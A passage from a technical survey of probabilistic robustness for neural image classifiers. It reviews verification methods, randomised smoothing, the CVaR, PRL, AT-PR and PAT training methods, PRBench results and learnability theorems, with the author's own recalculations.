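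Better cuts postpone this explosion. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples points in the most probable undecided box, keeps mainly those whose outputs lie near the safety boundary, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's leaves become the new boxes, so the cuts tend to follow the boundary. The method was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound. For Gaussian noise, it starts from a bounded region with a probability of, for example, 99.999%. It never examines what lies outside that region, so in this example it can't prove that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ (own calculation).

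Other tools handle harder problems by giving guarantees that hold with high probability instead of certainty. *RF-ProVe*, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), uses a method inspired by random forests to find regions of inputs that produce a given output. It guarantees with high probability that only a small fraction of the points in those regions produce a different output.

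### Splitting neurons instead

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025), the strongest method for image-sized inputs, picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and creates a branch for each sign. Within a branch that ReLU is linear, so the linear bounds on the margin are tighter. For each branch, the method computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the noise produces the branch's signs and the label stays correct, then adds these bounds over all branches. It stops when the total lower bound reaches the required probability or the total upper bound falls below it. Wang and Tsiotras prove that for ReLU networks this always happens in finite time if the branch probabilities are exact.

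The experiments tested whether correctly classified inputs kept their label with probability at least 95% under slight Gaussian noise, which corresponds to ρ = 0.05, with a limit of 120 seconds per input. The table gives the share of cases that each method decided. The last column shows the better result from two versions of BaB-prob, which differ in how they choose the next neuron.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
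|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 networks from a verification contest | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

The fully connected CIFAR-10 network has about 12.6 million weights (own calculation), and BaB-prob took an average of seven seconds per input. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are harder because one layer can contain tens of thousands of neurons. Splitting inputs still works much better when the network has only five inputs.

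These verdicts, however, are statistical and not strict proofs. Computing a branch's probability exactly is slow in high dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling and report a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. Plain sampling can reach the same confidence at ρ = 0.05 with 180 error-free draws (own calculation), which take a fraction of a second on any network. As run, BaB-prob therefore gives an evaluator no stronger guarantee than plain sampling. It is valuable as a framework because it would give certainty if someone found a fast way to bound the branch probabilities exactly.

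### Guarantees for unseen inputs

A proof for one photograph applies only to that photograph, so a claim about future inputs has to treat the input as random too. Three methods do this in different ways.

*Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues) presents an algorithm, PROLIP, that tries to prove the pairwise property described earlier, that two random inputs close to each other usually have similar outputs. It assumes a generative model, a second network that turns random normal numbers into realistic inputs. PROLIP takes a box of those random numbers, computes a second box that contains every input the generative model can produce from them, and bounds how fast the classifier's output can change within that second box. If the bound is low enough, PROLIP adds the probability of the first box to a running total. This probability is easy to compute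 because the random numbers are normal and independent.

This proof uses no sampling, but it covers only the inputs that the generative model produces. If the model never generates a rare kind of photograph, the guarantee does not apply to it. The number of boxes can also grow quickly. For a model that takes 20 random numbers as input, halving every axis once creates about a million boxes (own calculation). Mangal and colleagues only sketch the full search.

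Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, draw a sample of real inputs instead. For each input X they record two numbers: the classifier's confidence in its prediction, and the distance R(X) to the nearest point with a different label. A verifier or an attack supplies the distance. Suppose no input in the sample has a confidence of at least c and a distance below ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, it then follows that

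Pr over X of [ R(X) < ε, given confidence ≥ c ] < η/p_min,

where p_min is a lower limit on the share of inputs with that much confidence, and η controls the sample size.

The proof uses an η-net, a sample that contains at least one point from every region of probability η or more in a chosen family. ("ε-net" is the usual name, with ε as a probability and not a radius.) Here the family consists of all regions of the form "confidence at least c, distance below ε" in a plane with only two axes. The sample size therefore doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the network. Apart from a negligible term, the standard bound requires N inputs with

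N ≥ (2 / (η ln 2)) · (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln 2N).

For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 6,500. If at least a fifth of all inputs have the required confidence, fewer than 5% of those inputs can have an error within the radius. An evaluator who fixed one radius and one confidence level in advance would need only 299 inputs to limit the joint probability to 1%. With the larger sample, the guarantee covers every combination of radius and confidence level, so the evaluator can choose the radius after seeing the results (own calculation).

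Only the inputs are random in this guarantee, and the perturbation is the worst that the verifier or attack can find. If the distances come from an attack, the guarantee holds only for that attack, because a stronger one might find errors closer to the input. Blohm and colleagues allow other notions of robustness, so an evaluator could replace R(X) with the largest radius at which X meets the tolerance ρ. This would guarantee probabilistic robustness for unseen inputs, with a further allowance for errors in measuring each radius.

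*Get Global Guarantees* makes both the input and the perturbation random. Its "tower robustness" is the probability that the classifier labels a random perturbation of a random input correctly, which is the average noise accuracy under another name. The aim is to remove the tolerance and the confidence level from the final score, since both complicate comparisons. Let s be the probability that a random input passes a test for tolerance ρ, where the test gives a wrong verdict with probability at most α. The tower robustness then lies between

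(1 − ρ)(s − α)/(1 + α) and 1 − ρ + ρs/(1 − α).

With s = 90%, ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the limits are 80.1% and 99.95%. The lower limit is valid but looser than necessary, because a sign error in the derivation gives 1 + α instead of 1 − α. Correcting the error raises the limit to 88.6%. Even then, using ρ to bound the average has little benefit, because testing one random perturbation of each of 10,000 random inputs would estimate an average near 90% to within 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence (own calculation).

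The methods in this table make different claims, even though several describe theirs as probabilistic.

| Method | Input | Perturbation | Chance of a wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVEN, bounded noise | fixed | random | none |
| BaB-prob, as run | fixed | random | from Monte Carlo draws |
| PROLIP | random pair from a generative model | the difference within the pair | none |
| Blohm and colleagues | random | worst one found | from the sample of inputs |
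| *Get Global Guarantees* | random | random | from estimating s on a finite sample |

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also measures how often a classifier is right under noise, but it turns the answer into a worst-case guarantee. It does so by replacing the classifier. The smoothed classifier g takes an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, and returns the label that the original classifier h gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if h outputs the correct label on a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x, then g is correct at every point within the Euclidean distance

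R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.23, the same as the half-space distance given earlier. When an attacker moves the input, all the noisy copies shift with it. For a given initial share of errors, the share grows fastest when the errors fill a half-space, and even then they reach a majority only at distance R. The vote is therefore safe within R for any arrangement of errors.

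In practice p has to be estimated by sampling, so the radius holds only at a stated confidence level. The operator must also deploy g itself, so every prediction takes many runs of the network.

A small ρ for h does not guarantee such a radius for h, because a thin spike of errors like the one described earlier can reach almost to x. The spike barely affects the vote at any nearby point, so it doesn't change g's prediction there, but an attacker can fool h with a single point inside the spike.

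Majority voting also guarantees little under the uniform noise that most ProbAcc scores use. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise in a Euclidean ball of radius ε, a failure probability of 0.01 guarantees a correct majority vote only up to a distance of 0.024ε from the image (own calculation).

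## Training a classifier to meet the tolerance

A network that fails its tolerance needs retraining on random draws from r, on the worst fraction ρ of those draws, or on perturbations that an attack finds. Published comparisons rank these options differently, partly because they include different images in their scores. When the score includes every test image, plain training on random noise does better than its reputation suggests.

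### Replacing the quantile with a tail average

The natural objective is the ρ-essential supremum of the cross-entropy over perturbations, averaged over the training images. The ρ-essential supremum is a quantile, so only perturbations whose loss is at that level affect it. For example, if the trainer draws 20 perturbations of an image at ρ = 0.1, two losses may exceed the quantile. The third largest loss is therefore the estimate, and it alone determines how that image changes the network.

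The quantile is also not convex, which means that the average of two losses can have a quantile above the average of their quantiles. For example, if one loss is 1 on 1% of the perturbations and 0 elsewhere, and another is 1 on a different 1% and 0 elsewhere, both have a quantile of 0 at ρ = 0.01. Their average is 0.5 on 2% of the perturbations, so its quantile is 0.5 (own calculation).

Robey and colleagues therefore minimise CVaR, the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. In the example, the CVaR is 1 for each loss and 0.5 for their average, which is consistent with convexity. Every loss in the tail contributes to the update, and Nemirovski and Shapiro had shown that no convex upper bound on the quantile is tighter. Although CVaR is convex in the losses, the loss is still not a convex function of a deep network's weights, so training can end in a poor solution, as it can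 with any objective.

### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm uses the formula given earlier, in which CVaR is the minimum over α of α + E[(ℓ − α)₊]/ρ. At the minimum, α is the cut-off above which the worst fraction ρ of the losses lies. For each batch of B images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Assign each image its own number α, a guess at the cut-off.
2. Draw M perturbations of each image from r and compute the M losses.
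3. Compute the slope of the formula in α, which is 1 − (number of losses at or above α)/(ρM).
4. Subtract the slope, times a step size, from α.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh perturbations, T times in all.
6. For each image, add up the gradients of the losses that exceed α, with respect to the network's weights, and divide by ρM. Average the result over the batch.
7. Move the weights a short distance against this average gradient, then take the next batch.

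Suppose ρ = 0.1 and M = 20, so ρM = 2. If five losses exceed α, the slope is −1.5 and α rises. If only one does, the slope is 0.5 and α falls. The value of α does not change when exactly two of the 20 losses exceed it, which is the required 10%.

Steps 2 to 5 replace the attack in adversarial training. An attack searches thousands of pixel values for a maximum and may get stuck. The search here adjusts one number in a convex problem and needs no gradient with respect to the image. Robey and colleagues conclude that their method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but the search requires many draws. With M = 20 and T = 5, each image goes through the network 100 times before the weights change, compared with about 11 forward and backward passes for a ten-step PGD attack and the update that follows (own calculation). When Zhang and colleagues timed both methods for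 PRBench, CVaR training took 61 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 and PGD training took 30.

### Twenty samples cannot represent a 1% tail

Robey and colleagues found that more draws gave more robust networks and settled on M = 20, the largest number they tried. At ρ = 0.01, the tail of 20 draws contains only 0.2 of a draw. The slope in step 3 is then 1 − 5 × (number of losses at or above α), which is negative whenever at least one loss lies above α. The formula is therefore smallest when α equals the largest of the 20 losses, and that loss is also the CVaR estimate.

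With 20 draws, the estimate would be the same at any tolerance of 0.05 or less, so lowering ρ from 0.05 to 0.01, or to one in a million, would not change the training. On average, the largest of 20 draws lies near the 95th percentile of the loss, and only 18% of 20-draw samples include any from the worst 1%. Getting one draw from the worst fraction ρ takes an average of 100 draws at ρ = 0.01 and 2,000 at the ρ = 0.0005 derived earlier for the stop-sign example (own calculation).

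The updates also become erratic when ρ is small. Step 6 gives each loss above α a weight of 1/(ρM). At ρ = 0.5 the weight is 0.1, and the ten largest losses together have a weight of 1. At ρ = 0.01 the weight is 5, so an image has five times its proper influence if one of its 20 losses exceeds α and no influence if none does. With the step size of 1 that Robey and colleagues used, one loss above α raises α by 4, and 20 losses raise it by 99. When no loss exceeds α, α falls by only 1 per step. After a large jump, the ten or fewer steps that they found sufficient would not bring α back down, and the image would drop out of that update (own calculation).

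This may be the instability at small ρ that Robey and colleagues report. Bungert and colleagues cut the step size for α to 0.1 when they trained on MNIST at ρ = 0.01, and acknowledge that the algorithms are limited at very small tolerances.

### The 2022 results

Robey and colleagues called the method probabilistically robust learning (PRL) and compared it with nine others on CIFAR-10. All ten methods used ResNet-18 and a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. The table gives results for five of them, in per cent. DALE is an adversarial training method that several of the same researchers published a year earlier.

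| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| PRL | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 50.02 | 82.90 |

PRL kept nearly all the clean accuracy of standard training and had the highest ProbAcc at all three tolerances tested. At ρ = 0.01, it led the best alternative by 5.65 points, slightly less than the "more than six" reported in the paper's text. Two earlier criteria that fall between the average and the worst case, including the power mean described at the start, scored below standard training.

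PRL's lead was smaller on the other two data sets. At ρ = 0.01, PRL reached 91.74% on SVHN, against 89.92% for training on random noise. On MNIST it reached 98.54%, against 98.34% for PGD training, but the PGD-trained network also classified 94.45% of attacked images correctly, compared with 26.03% for the PRL network.

Robey and colleagues also claim that lowering ρ raises adversarial accuracy and reduces clean accuracy. Bungert and colleagues trained with the same method at four values of ρ, building on the original code, and averaged the results over three runs. They chose among the saved networks by clean accuracy on held-out images.

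| Training ρ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under PGD | CIFAR-10, ProbAcc(0.01) | MNIST, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.74 | 1.99 | 81.57 | 1.68 |
| 0.3 | 89.97 | 7.20 | 80.87 | 3.02 |
| 0.1 | 88.28 | 0.19 | 78.28 | 8.94 |
| 0.01 | 81.73 | 0.24 | 69.96 | 10.76 |

On MNIST, lowering ρ improved accuracy under attack, but it remained far below the 94% achieved by PGD training. On CIFAR-10, lowering ρ to 0.01 reduced clean accuracy by nine points and gave no protection from attacks. It also lowered ProbAcc(0.01), which training with a tolerance of 0.01 should favour, to nine points below the figure that Robey and colleagues report for standard training. The repaired loss, which also penalises clean errors, did no better at ρ = 0.01.

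None of the four tolerances reproduced the original 88.55%, which may have come from a different training tolerance. Robey and colleagues tried eight values and don't report which one produced that result, only that larger values, up to 4, tended to do better. With a tolerance above 1, the algorithm no longer minimises a tail average. The slope in step 3 is then positive for any losses, so α falls at every step. Once α is negative, every loss exceeds it, and the update is the plain average gradient over 20 noisy copies, divided by ρ. This is ordinary noise training with more copies per image and a smaller step size (own calculation). If the original result used a tolerance of 1 or more, the best-known result for probabilistically robust learning did not come from focusing on the tail of the losses.

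### PRBench

Zhang and colleagues built PRBench because researchers had tested methods of training for probabilistic robustness with different measures and compared them with few adversarially trained networks. The benchmark covers 229 trained networks, seven data sets from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet, and ten architectures, including transformers. Its 13 training methods fall into four groups: standard training, adversarial training, training on random noise or on its tail, and a hybrid called AT-PR. For most data sets, the training radius is 8/255, or about 0.03. The evaluation uses 100 random perturbations per test image, at radii from about 0.03 to 0.12.

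The benchmark also uses several attacks. PGD uses gradient ascent to increase the cross-entropy. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the difference between class scores, which can still have a useful gradient where the cross-entropy is flat. AutoAttack is a fixed combination of attacks that needs no tuning.

The next table shows the main CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, in per cent. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's predicted probabilities. KL-PGD uses the same attack but trains directly on the attacked images. Zhang and colleagues added it as a diagnostic, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the training loss. PRBench computes ProbAcc only on images the network classifies correctly when clean, so the second-last column multiplies the published score by clean accuracy to give a share of all test images (own calculation).

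| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01), as published | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 33.45 | 0.00 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 46.53 | 44.01 | 98.24 | 84.8 | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 49.46 | 46.34 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 30 |
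| TRADES | 83.34 | 53.15 | 48.99 | 98.22 | 81.9 | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 48.43 | 44.77 | 98.14 | 85.9 | 27 |

Adversarial accuracy measured with a single attack can be misleading, as the CVaR network's 33.45% shows. PGD fooled the network on two thirds of the images, but the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack fooled it on all of them. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20 had already cut its accuracy from 41.79% to 33.45%, while the PGD-trained network lost less than two points. The CVaR network probably has errors as close to the images as an ordinary network does, but a loss surface that makes them hard for PGD to find. The 7.20% that Bungert and colleagues measured at ρ = 0.3 and the adversarial accuracies that Robey and colleagues plotted against ρ may be too high for the same reason, since both groups attacked their networks only with PGD.

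### Does probabilistic robustness come free?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the published column that adversarial training brings probabilistic robustness "for free". Every adversarially trained network scores at least 97.85%, higher than the networks trained with noise or CVaR. They also suggest, as a deliberately bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

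The order changes when all images are counted. Uniform-noise training comes first with 89.4%, followed by KL-PGD with 85.9% and standard training with 85.2%. PGD training is three points below standard training and seven below noise training, which takes a tenth of the time. The other adversarial methods in the benchmark range from 72.4% to 81.9% (own calculation). Adversarial training makes correct answers more stable under noise, but it also makes the network misclassify more images even without noise, and at the training radius this loss exceeds the gain.

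At larger radii, adversarial training looks better. The table gives the average share of all test images that the networks classify correctly both when clean and under uniform noise (own calculation from the PRBench figures). All the networks were trained at radius 8/255.

| Training | Radius 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
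| Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| PGD | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| AT-PR | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.4 |

PGD training overtakes uniform-noise training at a perturbation size between 0.08 and 0.10, and leads by 13 points at 0.12. This fits the geometry, because random noise moves an image only a short distance towards the decision boundary. A network that resists every perturbation of size 8/255 should therefore withstand much larger random ones.

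Gaussian-noise training matches PGD training at radius 0.12 and is well ahead at every smaller radius, with a clean accuracy of 93.32%. Gaussian noise caused more errors than uniform noise of the same nominal radius in all the CIFAR-10 networks that PRBench tested with both, so Gaussian-noise training probably exposed the network to stronger noise. If so, much of PGD's advantage at 0.12 comes from comparing it with a network trained on noise too weak for the test. Someone who expects wide noise can train on it directly. However, when the test noise is itself Gaussian with radius 0.12, PGD training leads Gaussian-noise training by 76.7% to 65.8% (own calculation).

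The case for using adversarial training against random noise is even weaker for large pretrained networks. On PRBench, ViT-Large, a transformer with 307 million parameters, has a ProbAcc(0.01) over all CIFAR-10 images of 94.9% after standard training, 96.0% after uniform-noise training and 86.5% after PGD training. Even at radius 0.12, PGD training has the lowest average score, at 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for standard training and 89.1% for uniform-noise training (own calculation). An epoch took 82 seconds with uniform noise and 950 seconds with PGD.

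Stability under random noise, over a wide range of radii, therefore comes "for free" only to someone who needs protection from attacks anyway and has accepted the loss of clean accuracy. For someone who faces only random noise of roughly known strength, the benchmark results favour training on that noise. The results still support a narrower version of the bold hypothesis, because CVaR training took 20 times as long as uniform-noise training and scored worse on every noise measure.

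The three studies can now be set side by side. All the figures are for ProbAcc(0.01) on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at a radius of about 8/255, as percentages of all test images. (The first two columns also credit a few images that are wrong when clean but pass under noise.)

| Training | Robey and colleagues | Bungert and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.2 | not tested | 85.2 |
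| Random noise | 79.2 | not tested | 89.4 |
| CVaR | 88.6 | 70.0 to 81.6 | 83.2 |
| PGD | 82.3 | not tested | 82.2 |

The two studies that tested PGD training found almost identical results for it, but their results for other methods differ more. In the 2022 study, noise training had no effect and CVaR added nine points, whereas in PRBench noise training added four points and CVaR subtracted two. Differences in learning rates, stopping points or the training ρ could explain this, but no study has isolated the cause. Until one does, a lead of a few points for any of these methods is weak evidence that it will lead on other data.

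### Training on the widest error region

*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AT-PR, the slowest method in the benchmark. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, which may lie on a narrow peak that random noise almost never hits. AT-PR instead searches for a wide region of errors. In Zhao's formulation, the inner problem is to find the adversarial example surrounded by the largest ball that contains only errors. The network then trains on that example, in the hope that correcting it will remove more of the error volume.

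The problem has no analytical solution, so AT-PR approximates it. In the PRBench version, PGD starts from several random points and produces five candidate errors for each image. The algorithm estimates each candidate's distance from the decision boundary and trains on the one farthest from it. Because of this search, an epoch takes 160 seconds, more than five times as long as with PGD training and over 50 times as long as with noise training.

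In high dimensions, the width of a ball containing only errors is a doubtful guide to the probability of error. For a CIFAR-10 image, a ball with half the radius ε fills about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the ε-ball, so errors common enough to matter at any practical tolerance must extend far beyond any such ball. If the decision boundary is flat, the centre of the widest all-error ball is the point furthest beyond the boundary, which is also where the worst-case attack ends up. AT-PR and PGD training can therefore differ only where the boundary curves (own calculation). This may be why their published ProbAcc(0.01) scores are so close, at 98.24% and 98.01% respectively.

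In PRBench, AT-PR had 2.5 points more clean accuracy than PGD training, and this produced most of its advantage over all images. In a later comparison, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues, a team that also includes Zhao, trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 and on the 100-class CIFAR-100. In all four cases, AT-PR was less accurate than PGD training, both on clean images and under a PGD attack. AT-PR's published score under the strongest noise was higher in all four. If the published scores exclude images misclassified without noise, as they appear to, AT-PR's score over all images was lower in three of the four (own calculation).

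### Weighting the perturbations

The newest method, from September 2026, is probabilistic adversarial training (PAT), which Zhang and colleagues propose in the same paper. For each training image, PAT starts from a random image, then repeatedly adds noise and takes a step that moves it closer to the training image and raises the loss. This procedure, Langevin dynamics, draws samples from a distribution that favours nearby images with high losses. PAT then weights each sample in the batch in proportion to exp(−β × loss), so the samples with the highest losses count for less.

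The justification is a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer under noise, written with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ), an entropy and a normalising constant. When these are written out, nearly everything cancels and the bound becomes

Pr[error] ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss at any error).

By Markov's inequality, the failure probability is at most the average loss divided by the smallest loss at an error. For cross-entropy, that smallest loss is at least ln 2, so an average loss below 0.0069 guarantees a failure probability below 1% (own calculation). Training can lower this bound only by reducing the average loss under noise, which is what noise training minimises. A convergence theorem in the paper also shows that, with enough perturbations per image, the weighted update approaches the average gradient under Gaussian noise,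 which is the gradient noise training uses.

In practice, PAT draws only one perturbation per image and compares weights across the whole batch. The theoretical weights would then nearly eliminate the hard images, so Zhang and colleagues shrink β to a value such as 0.001. At that value, a sample whose loss is 5 higher gets only 0.5% less weight (own calculation). They nevertheless report that removing the weights lowered one CIFAR-100 score from 67.12% to 63.98%. A drop that large could well be chance variation between training runs, since the weights are so nearly equal. The effect of the weights varies far more in another pair of results from the same experiment. Adding them to one-step adversarial training raised a network's accuracy under PGD from zero to 42.63% on CIFAR-10, but left it at zero for the same architecture on CIFAR-100.

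PAT had the highest published noise scores among the nine methods compared, for both architectures, both data sets and all four noise levels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it scored 80.62% under the strongest noise, compared with 77.03% for PGD training, but its accuracy under a PGD attack was lower, at 32.53% compared with 45.80%. If the noise scores are multiplied by clean accuracy (own calculation), PAT still leads under the strongest noise for all four combinations of architecture and data set. Under the weakest noise, the leader in all four is clean logit pairing, an older method that trains on clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked copies.

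None of the nine methods trains on random noise, which is much faster and minimises the same bound directly. The comparison therefore can't show whether searching for adversarial perturbations and weighting them improves on training with random noise.

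## How much data is needed and what accuracy is attainable

All the training methods above choose a network by its loss on a finite set of images, and the network may do worse on new ones. Learning theory studies how many images are needed to keep that difference small. Even with unlimited data, accuracy is limited because some images could reasonably belong to more than one class.

### Samples, VC dimension and proper learning

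A learner receives randomly drawn labelled inputs and a family of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture. Its sample complexity is the number of inputs it needs to produce, with high probability, a classifier whose risk is within η of the lowest in the family.

For the ordinary 0-1 loss, this number is proportional to V/η², where V is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, if each classifier in a family assigns class 1 to everything right of some cut-off on a line, the VC dimension is 1. A single point can get either label, but with two points, the left one can't be in class 1 while the right one is in class 0.

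A proper learner returns a classifier from the family, for example a single trained network. An improper learner may return a classifier outside the family, such as a majority vote of several networks.

A robust loss complicates the analysis because it depends on the classifier's labels throughout the ball around an input. For a proper learner that minimises the training loss, the amount of data needed depends on the largest number of inputs on which the classifiers in the class can produce every pattern of robust passes and failures. This number can be large even when the VC dimension V is 1.

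### A family that a tolerance makes easy

In Proposition 4.2, Robey and colleagues show that for any ρ₀ below 1/2, there is a family of classifiers for which adversarially robust learning needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) inputs. Learning the same family at any tolerance between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. Both numbers are also multiplied by 1/η². The family is built for the chosen ρ₀, so the proposition doesn't show that tolerating errors reduces the data needed for any particular network architecture.

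The construction takes m inputs with separate balls, where m is log₂(1/ρ₀), rounded up, plus 1. Each classifier assigns class 1 everywhere except on a few tiny pieces, at most one per ball, which together fill no more than ρ₀ of any ball. An adversary can find even the smallest piece, so the family can produce every pattern of passes and failures on the m inputs. At a tolerance of ρ₀ or more, the pieces are too small to change whether an input passes, so every input of class 1 passes and every input of class 0 fails, whichever classifier the learner picks. All the classifiers therefore have the same risk, and the learner needs data only to estimate it (own calculation).

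At ρ₀ = 0.01, m is only 8, but the logarithm comes only from the size of the pieces chosen in the proof. With smaller pieces, the same construction makes the adversarial number arbitrarily large for the same ρ₀ (own calculation). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* restates the result with the logarithm, for ρ₀ up to 0.3 and every tolerance of at least ρ₀.

### A family that stays hard

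Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. For every ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, there is a family of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the hard threshold, however much data it has (Theorem 2). The proof uses the usual uniform noise on a ball.

The construction puts every input exactly on the threshold. Suppose ρ = 0.01 and two inputs of class 1 have separate balls. Every classifier in the family mislabels the same block in each ball, filling exactly 1% of the ball. Some classifiers also mislabel an extra piece that fills 0.1% of the ball.

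| Classifier | Failure probability, first input | Failure probability, second input | Inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | 1% | 1% | both |
| h₁₀ | 1.1% | 1% | second |
| h₀₁ | 1% | 1.1% | first |
| h₁₁ | 1.1% | 1.1% | none |

The four classifiers produce every pattern of passes and failures, but the VC dimension is still 1 because no two classifiers share an extra piece. Two points always get the same label if they are in pieces of the same classifier, and never both get class 0 if they are in pieces of different classifiers.

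Adding a third input shows why a proper learner fails. Suppose the family contains only the three classifiers that fail on exactly one input, and the data consist of two of the three inputs. The classifier that fails on the missing input is then perfect, but a learner that has seen only one input has to guess which of the other two is missing. With 3m inputs, classifiers that each fail on m of them, and data drawn from the 2m on which one of them succeeds, a proper learner that has seen m examples has an average risk of at least 25% (own calculation). Raman and colleagues state this as a probability of at least 1/7 that the risk exceeds 1/8. An improper learner could return a classifier with no extra pieces, which the family doesn't contain.

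The two theorems are compatible because each is only a claim that some family exists. In the first family, all the errors together fit within the tolerance. In the second, the block uses up the whole tolerance, so any further error pushes the total over it.

The second family is also very sensitive to the tolerance. In the example, every input passes with every classifier if the tolerance rises to 1.1%, and every input fails if it drops to 0.99%. Each ball must also hold about ten million separate pieces to defeat a learner that sees just ten examples, so the average piece fills less than 10⁻⁷ of the ball (own calculation). The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it gives little reason to expect trouble with real networks.

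For ρ = 0, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had already proved the corresponding result in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019). *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that proper adversarially robust learning works when the regions close to the classifiers' decision boundaries themselves form a family of finite VC dimension. According to the paper, most natural families should meet this condition.

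### A continuous loss or a stricter benchmark

One of the two ways Raman and colleagues offer to recover proper learning is to replace the hard threshold with a loss that changes gradually with the failure probability, such as the ramp loss. Every family of classifiers with finite VC dimension is then learnable by minimising the average loss on the training data.

The proof limits how well the family can fit random labels. For any fixed perturbation, the perturbed inputs are a set of points, so the VC dimension limits this fit. Averaging over perturbations can't improve the fit, and a loss with slope L multiplies it by at most L. The required number of inputs grows as L², apart from a logarithm. The ramp has slope 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.01 its bound on the number of inputs is 10,000 times the bound for the average error under noise (own calculation).

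Learning with such losses does not require finite VC dimension. For example, the classifiers that assign class 1 everywhere except at finitely many points can label any finite set of points in every way, so the VC dimension is infinite. But continuous noise hits the exceptional points with probability zero, so all these classifiers have the same failure probabilities and no data is needed to choose among them (own calculation).

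The other remedy keeps the threshold but changes the comparison. The learner minimises the share of training inputs that fail at a stricter tolerance ρ*, and its risk at ρ is then at most η above the lowest risk in the family at ρ*. By Theorem 9, the number of inputs needed is of order

V/((ρ − ρ*)²η²),

apart from a logarithm and a term for the confidence level. The proof uses a loss that is 0 up to p(x) = ρ* and rises in a straight line to 1 at p(x) = ρ. This loss lies between the two hard thresholds, and its slope of 1/(ρ − ρ*) is finite, so the argument above applies to it. The learner never has to compute it.

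For ρ = 0.01 and ρ* = 0.005, the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)² is 40,000. If V is 1,000 and η is 0.05, the formula gives 16 billion inputs, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 (own calculation). This is an upper bound with an unstated constant, so it doesn't show that this much data is necessary.

A different intermediate loss reduces the dependence on the tolerance to a logarithm (own calculation). This loss uses k random perturbations of each input and counts the input as failed if the share of errors exceeds the midpoint between ρ* and ρ. With k of order ln(1/η)/(ρ − ρ*)², it almost always fails an input with p(x) > ρ and passes one with p(x) ≤ ρ*. For any fixed choice of perturbations, the results on n inputs depend only on the labels of nk points, which the family can label in at most (enk/V)^V ways. The number of inputs needed therefore grows with V ln k instead of V/(ρ − ρ*)².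 Some logarithmic growth is unavoidable for proper learners, because the hard family makes them fail with m examples using pieces that shrink exponentially in m.

Neither remedy solves the hard family. Its blocks alone give every classifier a ramp loss of 1 on every input, and every input also fails at any ρ* below 0.01. The benchmark in both cases is therefore a risk of 100%, which any classifier meets. The guarantees are useful only if some classifier in the family keeps the failure probability well below ρ on most inputs.

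### Worst-case training gives a guarantee under any noise

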